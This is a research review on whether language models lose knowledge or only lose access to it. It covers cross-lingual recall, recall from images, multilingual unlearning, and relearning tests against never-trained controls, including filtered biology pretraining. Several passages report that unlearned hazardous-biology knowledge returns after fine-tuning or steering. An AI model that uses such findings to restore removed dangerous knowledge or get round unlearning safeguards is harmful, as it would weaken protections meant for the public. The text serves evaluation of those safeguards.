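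When the prompt included the article's text in its original language, transfer reached 96.0%. The model could read a fact in one language and state it in another, so Goldman and colleagues conclude that its main difficulty was retrieving stored facts across languages. This conclusion may not hold for smaller models. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a pair of documents, only one of which contained the fact, and asked about it in English and in that document's language. Commercial models such as GPT-5.5 did about equally well in both languages. Three open models with eight billion weights did 12 to 18 percentage points worse in English, even though the prompt contained the answer. Some of the failures of small models on *ECLeKTic* could have the same cause.

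### Facts that models recall from a name but not from a picture

Many language models also accept pictures. Developers often build these vision-language models by attaching an image-processing network to an existing language model. A user can then ask "When was this tower built?" about a photograph of the Eiffel Tower instead of naming it.

A wrong answer to such a question could mean that the model did not recognise the tower, never knew the date, or failed to connect the two. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the last possibility in seven models. They kept a question only if the model could name the thing in the picture and answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They dropped questions that the model could answer from a meaningless image, such as random dots, because those answers had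 to be guesses.

On the remaining questions, the models answered 84.7% correctly when given the name and 42.1% when given the picture. The selection favours names somewhat, because the model had already answered every question correctly with the name present, but this could hardly account for a gap of more than 40 points. The gap was wider in simple arithmetic, where the models solved 98.7% of sums such as "5 + 17" but only 31.3% when the 5 was a handwritten digit in a picture.

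In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found smaller gaps in a wider range of models. They also discarded pictures that a model misidentified, and 11 of 14 models still recalled fewer facts from pictures than from names. LLaVA-1.5-7B recalled 30% of facts from names and 19% from pictures, GPT-4o recalled 77% and 73%, and two Gemma 3 models showed no loss. With 1,000 questions for each model, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. For models made by adding an image network to a language model, the score for names came from the original language model, before it was trained on images. That training may have erased some facts, so part of these models' loss could be a storage deficit.

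### Recognition that comes too late

Venhoff and colleagues propose that the models with large gaps recognise the picture too late in the calculation. When a language model processes "Perito Moreno Glacier", its early layers retrieve facts about the glacier at the position of the name, and later layers select the one that answers the question. A picture enters the network in a form that does not resemble words. If the model identifies the glacier only in the middle layers, the signal has already passed the early layers that would have retrieved "Argentina".

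They tested this in three LLaVA models, which had large gaps, and in two models with small gaps or none. Probes could identify the pictured object from the early layers of the other two models, but only from the middle and later layers of the LLaVA models. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) reports a common mistake that also fits the explanation. Models shown a picture of a person and asked to name that person's spouse or parent often name the person in the picture instead, as if they had run out of layers after recognising the face.

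In a more direct test, Venhoff and colleagues took questions that the original language model answered correctly and the LLaVA model got wrong. They recorded the early-layer activity that the name produced in the original model and copied it into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they copied the same activity to random positions. The difference suggests that this early activity was part of what the LLaVA models lacked. But as in other patching experiments, the copied activity may itself have supplied the fact.

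Letting a model reason in writing before it answers gives it no new information from outside. The model can first write the name of what the picture shows, and that name then passes through the early layers like any other word. With written reasoning, Pixtral-Large's accuracy on questions about pictures rose from 56% to 71%, almost level with the 72% that its original language model reached when given names. Pixtral-Large therefore had an access deficit, at least for the facts it regained. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve.

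Recent models reason in this way by default, and their main difficulty now seems to be an earlier step, recognising what is pictured. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested four of them on 1,257 questions about pictures. In 76.3% of the errors, the model had mistaken the pictured thing for something else. When the question named the thing instead, the models answered 84.9% of these correctly, so in roughly two-thirds of all the errors they had the facts but had not recognised the picture. That failure could itself be one of either access or storage, since a model may never have learned what the thing looks like.

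The models clearly had the knowledge to identify some of the pictures. Min and colleagues selected pictures that a model identified correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. By the criterion of item consistency, this variation suggests unreliable access. They then took a failed attempt and inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning just before its first wrong idea. A distinctive detail, such as the keys that painters traditionally give Saint Peter, raised accuracy by 13.3 points over inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1 points. The distinctive details were strong cues, because the researchers kept only those from which another language model could name the subject without seeing the picture.

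### A shared answer that fails to come out in the right language

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* supports the explanation that gaps between languages arise when the model finds the answer in a form common to several languages but then fails to express it in the language of the question. Late recognition does not explain these gaps, since a translated question names its subject in words from the start.

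The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about 200 invented authors in a single language, so the model could not have learned them in any other. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well its meaning matched the correct one. A model that had learned the facts in English scored 93 on English questions but 10 to 15 on questions in Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish. When the researchers instructed it to answer in English, its scores rose by 61 points on German questions and by 27 to 30 points on questions in the other three languages. The model must therefore have been able to retrieve many of the facts from German questions even when it failed to give them in German.

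When the model had learned the facts in Chinese, telling it to answer in Chinese helped less, adding only 10 to 12 points, so most of those failures had another cause. A German question contains the author's name in the same letters as the English training text. That name, together with an instruction to use English, may be enough for the model to recall a memorised English sentence. The original failure would still be one of access, but this explanation relies less on the two languages sharing a store of meaning.

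The model's internal activity also fits this explanation. The same question in two languages produced similar activity in most layers and diverged only in the final ones, where the model prepares its output. Telling the model to answer in English reduced this divergence. But even unrelated questions produced fairly similar activity, and the paper acknowledges that similarity does not show that the model is retrieving the same fact.

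A comparable test on *ECLeKTic* would be to ask a question in Japanese and request the answer in Portuguese. If a model that had failed to answer in Japanese succeeded in Portuguese, it would have found the fact both times and failed only to put it into Japanese.

### Unlearning in one language, testing in another

The researchers then made these models unlearn two of the 200 authors, about 40 questions, in one language at a time. They mainly used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the models to prefer replies such as "I'm not sure" to the correct answer. The table gives Qwen's scores on questions about the two authors in the language it had learned about them in, averaged over five pairs of authors.

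| Learned in | Before | After unlearning in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 86 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 87 | 4 | 80 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 89 | 84 | 5 | 92 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 82 | 70 | 83 | 4 |

Unlearning nearly always worked when it was done in the language in which the model had learned the answers, but unlearning in a different language usually left most of them available. Someone who tested the model only in the language used for unlearning would often have overestimated how much was gone. English was the main exception, since unlearning in English removed about half of what the model had learned in German or Turkish. The paper suggests that effects spread furthest from the languages with a lot of training data, English and Chinese. These scores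 support that only for English, because unlearning in Chinese spread less than unlearning in German.

The oddest result is in the Turkish row. Before unlearning, the model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 on English questions, yet training it not to answer those questions cut its Turkish score from 99 to 44. The paper's explanation is that English questions reach the same internal representation as Turkish ones, which the training disrupts. A simpler explanation is that DPO may teach the model to say it doesn't know whenever it sees one of the authors' names, which look much the same in English, German and Turkish. Russian and Chinese normally write foreign names in their own scripts, and English unlearning had little effect on what Qwen had learned in those languages.

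The effects of unlearning spread further across languages in Gemma2-9B. Unlearning in English cut the model's scores on what it had learned in Turkish from 91 to 8, in Russian from 90 to 30 and in Chinese from 91 to 49, though these figures come from single runs. The effects of gradient ascent, which does not teach refusals, also spread from English to Turkish in Gemma, so learned refusals cannot fully explain the spread.

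Much of this lost knowledge was still recoverable. The steering patterns described earlier came from English questions about other authors, yet they restored some of the answers about the two unlearned authors in all five languages. Patterns from Chinese questions also worked. Their best recovery scores in Qwen ranged from 38% for Russian to 68% for English. Random patterns of the same size had much smaller and less consistent effects. The suppression seems to be partly the same in every language, since a pattern from one language could lift it in another.

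The researchers chose the steering strength on the same questions they used to measure recovery, and describe the result as an upper bound. In Qwen, they also applied that strength to the random patterns, which might have done better at a strength chosen for them.

### Suppression or collapse

A model could also fail in a second language because unlearning has damaged its ability to write that language. Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, use a method called LENS to distinguish this damage from suppression of the targeted content. They tried to make four models of about 12 to 14 billion weights stop endorsing the narratives that NATO expansion forced Russia into war with Ukraine and that the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it. They unlearned each narrative separately in up to four languages or scripts: English, Ukrainian, and simplified and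 traditional Chinese. The study therefore cannot show how unlearning spreads between languages.

Their score rewards a drop in endorsements and penalises empty, repetitive or broken text:

score = s × (1 − g)²

Here s is the share of the original endorsements that disappeared, and g is the share of answers that became unusable. If 90% of a model's endorsements disappear but half its answers become unusable, it scores 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23. If 70% disappear and 5% of its answers become unusable, it scores about 0.63.

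The best versions usually came from the middle of training. Earlier versions still endorsed the narrative, and later ones often stopped endorsing it mainly because their answers had become unusable. In the selected versions, endorsements of the Taiwan narrative fell by 77% on direct questions, with 3.5% of answers unusable, and by 58% on questions that asked the model to compare explanations. The training had used only direct questions, so the effect spread only partly to other forms of question.

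A model can score well and still be damaged. TAIDE-Gemma scored a perfect 1.0 on the Taiwan narrative in English, but the reported figures imply that its perplexity on answers it was supposed to keep rose from about 1.9 to 220. Gemma scored 0.98 on the same task, and its perplexity rose only from about 1.5 to 1.7.

After DPO, the Qwen models lost at most three points on questions about the other authors in any language that the researchers had not used for unlearning. The models could still write Turkish and answer questions about those authors, so collapse does not explain the spread between languages.

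### Unlearning through pictures or text

Benchmarks such as CLEAR and MLLMU-Bench test unlearning with pictures of people as well as with text. The results are harder to interpret because unaltered models already show gaps between the two. In Ashok and colleagues' experiment, a model answered 85% of questions correctly from names and 42% from pictures. Suppose its scores after unlearning were 5% from names and 40% from pictures. Unlearning would have hardly changed the model's ability to answer from pictures, but without scores for both input types before and after unlearning, the 40% could be mistaken for partial forgetting.

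The work on late recognition also suggests which models might show such a result. In the LLaVA models, pictures bypass the early layers that retrieve facts from names. An unlearning method that changes only those layers could therefore block recall from a name without affecting what the model can still recall from a picture. Gemma 3 uses the same layers for names and pictures, so the method should affect recall from both. This pattern would support Venhoff and colleagues' explanation and expose a weakness in the unlearning method.

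### Separate copies, related facts and guesses

If a model fails a question in English but answers it correctly in Russian, it has some knowledge that produces the Russian answer, but this does not prove that the English failure is an access deficit. Training on the fact in both languages may have stored it twice, and unlearning could then have erased only the English copy. The model may also have inferred the Russian answer from related facts or guessed it.

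Guessing is the easiest of these to measure. Ashok and colleagues' meaningless images show how often a model answers correctly without knowing what the question is about. Related facts need a different control, because a model can use a glacier in a photograph to narrow down the country. Arbitrary facts, such as random birth years, would work because a model can't infer them from anything else. The invented authors are less suitable, since a model might infer something about an author's books from the author's birthplace.

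To test whether a model stores a separate copy of a fact in each language, researchers need to control what it learned in each one. Goldman and colleagues had to assume that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia was also rare in the rest of the model's training text in that language. Teaching the model invented facts would remove the need for this assumption. Researchers could teach it some facts in English only and others in both English and Russian, make it unlearn all of them in English, and then ask about them in Russian. If separate copies explain the surviving Russian answers, the model should answer correctly only about the facts it was taught in both languages.

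The Gemma results in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* allow a rough version of this comparison, though the study was not designed for it. One model learned about the authors in English only and another in all five languages. The table gives their scores on the two unlearned authors before and after DPO in English.

| Question in | Learned in English only: before | After | Learned in all five languages: before | After |
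|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97 | 3 | 92 | 0 |
| German | 86 | 13 | 97 | 27 |
| Russian | 47 | 7 | 97 | 58 |
| Turkish | 31 | 2 | 82 | 6 |
| Chinese | 12 | 8 | 90 | 79 |

In Russian, the model that had learned the facts only in English kept 15% of its score, while the model that had also learned them in Russian kept 60%. Most of the Russian answers that survived therefore depended on the Russian training, as expected if that training had created a separate copy of the facts. In Turkish, both models lost nearly everything, so learning the facts in Turkish had not produced a separate copy that could survive unlearning in English. The German results fell in between. In Chinese, the English-only model scored too low at the start for a useful comparison. These results come from one run of each model on about 40 questions.

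Even the Russian result has a second interpretation. Training in Russian could have added a new link to a single stored fact, and English unlearning could have blocked only the English link. The same ambiguity arose over single and multiple stores in patients. Mixing the languages after unlearning provides a partial test. If the model still answers an English question correctly in Russian, English input reaches the knowledge and the problem is in producing English output. If it fails that test but answers a Russian question correctly in English, the problem is in processing English input.

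A better test would change the fact instead of suppressing it. The experimenter would train the model in English to give a different birth year for an author, then ask for the year in Russian. If the model uses one stored fact for both languages, its Russian answer should change too, but if it has a separate Russian copy, it should still give the old year. Researchers have already used edits of this kind to study how models share facts between languages, though Goldman and colleagues caution that editing methods are far from perfect. If an edit changed only the path from the English question to its answer, the Russian answer would stay the same, and the result would be indistinguishable from that of a model with two copies.

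## Comparison with models that never had the knowledge

A capable language model learns new facts quickly, so fast relearning after unlearning does not prove that any of the old knowledge survived. To find out whether the earlier training helped, researchers need a control model that was never trained on those facts but otherwise matches the altered model and receives the same retraining.

The choice of control can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model has unlearned some facts about a virus and gets them right again after 100 steps of fine-tuning. A naive model that knows nothing about viruses needs 1,000 steps to learn the same facts. Another naive model, which knows virology in general but has never met these facts, needs 300. Savings, the share of training effort spared, then come out as follows:

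| Control | Steps for the control | Steps for the altered model | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows no virology | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| Knows general virology | 300 | 100 | 67% |

The altered model needs 900 fewer steps than the control with no knowledge of virology, but general knowledge of virology accounts for 700 of those steps. Only the other 200 are evidence that a trace of the specific facts survived. A control that had also learned the format of the test questions might need just 120 steps, which would reduce the savings to 17%.

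Which control is fair depends on what the unlearning was meant to remove. If the developer wanted to remove a few facts and keep the rest of virology, the control should be a model trained on the rest of virology but not on those facts. If the developer wanted to remove the whole subject, the control should be a model that was not trained on virology at all.

The control model also has to be retrained in the same way as the model being tested. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, checked accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and reported the best results. Picking the best of many scores raises the result even for a model that knows nothing, so the control needs the same search. This selection may partly explain why their control, which never had the knowledge, scored 31.2%, a little above guessing.

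### Image classifiers that forget individual pictures

It is hard to say where a subject such as virology ends, and harder still to find every training text that taught a model about it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *From Dormant to Deleted* by making image classifiers forget individual pictures. They could then create an exact control by retraining the same network from the same random starting weights on all the other pictures. Training took only about three hours on one graphics card.

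The main network had about 11 million weights and learned to sort 50,000 small pictures into ten classes over 300 passes through the data. About a dozen unlearning methods were then tried on it, each for 100 passes, to make it forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes. One method, SCRUB, pushes the network's predictions for those 500 pictures away from the original ones and holds its other predictions steady. Another, circuit breaking, does much the same to the network's internal activity.

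After either method, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was near 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the network for ten passes on only the pictures it was meant to remember, and accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%. The control's accuracy stayed just under 50% after the same fine-tuning.

The control's score shows that a network can classify about half of these pictures correctly from its general knowledge of aeroplanes, so a fall to 50% looks like complete forgetting. The fine-tuning did not improve the control's score, so it cannot have taught the network about the missing pictures and must have brought back something that the original training had left in the weights.

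This reasoning works only because the 500 pictures were unusual. When the researchers chose typical aeroplanes instead, the control model classified nearly all of them correctly without having seen them, so the test could no longer distinguish memory from ordinary recognition.

The amount of recovery depended on the method and on how long the unlearning lasted. The table compares two methods. One continues training on the retain set while steadily shrinking the weights, and the other adds random noise to every weight and then retrains on the retain set.

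| Method and passes of unlearning | Accuracy on forgotten pictures | After fine-tuning on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking weights, 10 passes | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Shrinking weights, 30 passes | 77.8% | 93.6% |
| Shrinking weights, 100 passes | 41.8% | 66.1% |
| Added noise, 1 pass | 43.5% | 61.1% |
| Added noise, 100 passes | 45.8% | 58.6% |

After 100 passes, adding noise and shrinking weights had both brought accuracy slightly below the control's. Fine-tuning then raised it above the control's, by roughly 10 points for added noise and more for shrinking weights. Some of the knowledge therefore seems to have survived both methods, even though added noise was among the most resistant methods in the study.

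Two other tests did not detect the surviving knowledge. Rounding the weights, which recovered forgotten facts in language models, recovered nothing in these networks. After SCRUB, a simple test for whether a picture had been in the training data was right 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the models whose knowledge returned most easily had weights close to those of the original model. Methods that moved the weights further made the knowledge harder to recover, but usually made the model somewhat less accurate on new pictures. Distance alone doesn't prove that knowledge was erased, because swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights without changing what the network computes.

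*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a different predictor of resistance for language models. It tests models that have unlearned facts about invented authors, and compares each with a model trained without those facts. Some models looked robust when retrained only on the facts they were meant to keep, but recovered most of the forgotten content when the retraining also included the forgotten facts. This recovery could include new learning, so the fair comparison is with a control retrained on the same facts.

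An unlearned model can also relearn more slowly than the control. *UNO* (2025) trained unlearned image generators for 50 steps on 20 examples of what they had forgotten. With handwritten digits, every unlearned generator regained less than a control retrained without the forgotten digits. With celebrity faces, they all regained more than the control, which suggests that some trace of the faces survived unlearning. The results come from a single run.

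The results for digits are harder to interpret. If the altered model in the virology example had needed 400 steps, its savings against the 300-step control would be −33%. Lost knowledge cannot explain negative savings, because the control never had the knowledge either. Negative savings mean that the unlearning has made the model harder to train, which could hide a surviving trace.

The same subtraction works for probes. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, a probe recognised the forgotten class 70.2% of the time in one unlearned classifier and 45.1% in a network retrained without the class. So only about 25 of the 70 percentage points are evidence of a trace.

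### Language models trained on filtered text

An exact control for a language model requires repeating pretraining, the most expensive part of development. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biological knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, which took about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations per model.

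The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents that contained two or more of 6,178 listed terms, such as the names of particular viruses. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In another version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored those that seemed harmless.

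They tested knowledge of the hazardous subject with ordinary multiple choice and by measuring the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own. Guessing would score 25% on both tests.

| Training text | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, then classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

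The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing when they could not compare the answer options, and they lost little general knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the removed subject, which took about 10,000 steps, or 17 hours on two powerful processors.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as existing safeguards added after training. If we treat that ratio as a comparison of relearning times, the safeguarded models had savings of over 90%. The estimate is rough because earlier researchers had tested many of those safeguards on other models and with other training settings.

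They also fine-tuned the models in the same way on Wikipedia articles, which gives clearer evidence because the articles taught little or nothing about the subject. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous biology did not change, but circuit breaking, applied to the model trained on unfiltered text, quickly stopped working. Since the articles did not teach the filtered models this knowledge, whatever returned in the circuit-broken model must already have been in its weights. Doshi and Stickland restored unlearned biology with ordinary web text, but did not compare their models with ones that had never had the knowledge. This result makes it more likely that their models had kept the knowledge too.

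### Fresh students and removable weights

Distillation may produce a model without the knowledge even if the original training text contained it. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher has unlearned a fact and its outputs no longer reflect it, the student cannot learn it, even if a trace remains in the teacher's weights. If the teacher then relearns the fact much faster than an equally capable student does, its weights probably still held a trace of the fact.

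The student is a valid control only if the teacher's outputs contain no trace of the knowledge. Distillation usually trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens. A teacher that never gives the right answer may still rank it above the wrong ones, and the student could learn that ranking.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, a 2025 study by Lee and others (a different team from the one behind the patching measure) used distillation to suppress capabilities robustly. The models had at most 500 million weights, and attempts to restore the capabilities lasted at most 500 steps. The filtered models faced 20 times as many steps, so the study shows less about how long the distilled models' ignorance would last.

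Selective gradient masking is an attempt to make knowledge removable from the start. The developer divides the weights into a general part and a removable part before training begins. When a training passage carries the label "hazardous", training adjusts only the removable part. For the general weights,

change = −η × (1 − m) × g

where g is the adjustment that would raise the loss fastest, η is the learning rate, and m is 1 for labelled passages and 0 for all others. After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero.

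In ordinary ablation, researchers have to find where a network stored something, while masking lets them choose the location in advance. But a hazardous passage without a label still changes the general weights. Those weights are also trained alongside the removable ones and may come to depend on them.

The natural control is a model trained on text without the labelled passages. If the masked model takes as long as the control to learn the subject, masking has removed about as much knowledge as filtering would have. If the masked model learns it faster, some of the knowledge probably spread into the general weights.

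### A simulated beginner without a control

Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, wanted to create an artificial beginner that people could practise teaching. They made the language model Mistral-7B unlearn parts of Python by training it to give plausible wrong answers. They used up to 903 multiple-choice questions on 16 topics for the unlearning, then tested the model with 730 other questions on the same topics.

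Accuracy fell from about 85% in the original model to about 75% after the mildest unlearning and below 50% after the two strongest settings. Song and colleagues then retrained the model either on the forgotten questions with their correct answers or on explanations from another language model acting as a coach. Both kinds of retraining raised accuracy, though not to its original level. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge had been suppressed rather than completely erased.

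Song and colleagues' controls do not support that conclusion, because both kinds of retraining taught Python. Hundreds of solved questions on a topic could help a real beginner answer other questions on it. They report no results for a model that had never learned the material, or for the original model given the same retraining. They argue that computing the loss only on the answers confined the training to the forgotten content, but a beginner would need to learn those same answers. They also claim in the abstract that unlearning gave more novice-like responses than prompting alone, but they list that comparison as future work in the paper.

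The claim about suppression is probably still true. Deeb and Roger recovered most of a model's original knowledge after it was trained on false answers, and Mistral may simply have learned to choose wrong options. Song and colleagues could check this by retraining the model on 12 of the 16 topics and testing it on the other four. However, Python topics overlap more than random birth years do.

A control model that never had the knowledge would be easier to make with an invented programming language. The researchers could train one copy of the model on the language, make that copy unlearn it, and then give the same training to a second copy that had never been exposed to it. The result might not apply to Python, because knowledge from fine-tuning can be easier to remove than knowledge from a model's original training.

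### Errors in the control itself

A filter can let some of the target knowledge through. The word list used by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the documents on the target subject in tests. If the filter misses each document independently 2% of the time, a fact that appears in five documents has a 90% chance of being removed completely, but a fact that appears in 200 will get through in about four of them on average. A filtered model may therefore have been trained on the most widely repeated facts, and would relearn them faster than a model that was never trained on them. Compared with that filtered model, an unlearned model would seem to retain less of the knowledge than it does.

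Filtering too much has the opposite effect. In one test, 56% of the documents that the word list flagged were not about the target subject. The filtered models probably also missed some ordinary biology, which would put them closer to the 1,000-step control than to the 300-step one. Some of their resistance to fine-tuning may come from this broader gap. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model whose filter removed only 0.94% of documents in the main training stage. It should have learned more of the surrounding biology, but it may also have learned more of the target subject.

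A model can also score well by inference, without remembering the fact. On the original biology test, anyone who always chose the longest answer would get 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped the multiple-choice questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone.

Even after this precaution, scores could rise without any correct teaching. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information, and expected that training on the result would make their filtered models worse at biology, but it often made their scores better. They suspect that text that resembled biology writing helped the models exploit clues in the questions. A rise in score after retraining therefore need not mean that a model has regained access to knowledge it already had.

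A model can also get the answer from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 further questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models had never learned the subject but did well when the abstract was in the prompt, so success on this test measures how well a model reads the abstract rather than what it has stored.

Failure with the abstract in view is more informative. When the researchers added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models tended not to give the correct answer even when the abstract was provided. Ignorance cannot explain this, because the same models could use the abstract before circuit breaking. The method must have blocked the use of biological information in general, which is an access fault. But these models had little stored knowledge of the subject to begin with, so finding such a block does not show that a model has the knowledge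 stored.

### Why patients rarely allow this control

The ideal control for a patient who has lost the word "elephant" would be the same person, with the same brain damage and the same other knowledge, who had never heard of elephants. Nobody can produce such a person, and another patient with the same disease has a different pattern of damage and learned different things before the illness.

Teaching the same patient both lost words and invented ones avoids differences between brains, but the words still differ in how much they connect with what the patient knows. An invented name for an abstract figure connects with almost nothing, while "elephant" may still connect with trunks, zoos and Africa. Those connections alone could explain faster relearning of "elephant", just as general virology accounted for 700 of the 900 steps in the hypothetical example.

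Real animals that the patient had never heard of, such as the okapi or the quoll, would be a closer match. The experimenter would need to know which animals those were, and few people take a detailed vocabulary test before they fall ill. Relatives can help, but they may not know whether the patient had heard of a particular animal.

A researcher can also copy a model and train each copy differently, while a patient has to learn both lists with the same brain. Practice on one list may help or interfere with the other, and a degenerative disease may progress between learning the first list and learning the second. Mixing the two lists within each session would spread the effects of decline evenly, but the lists could still affect each other.
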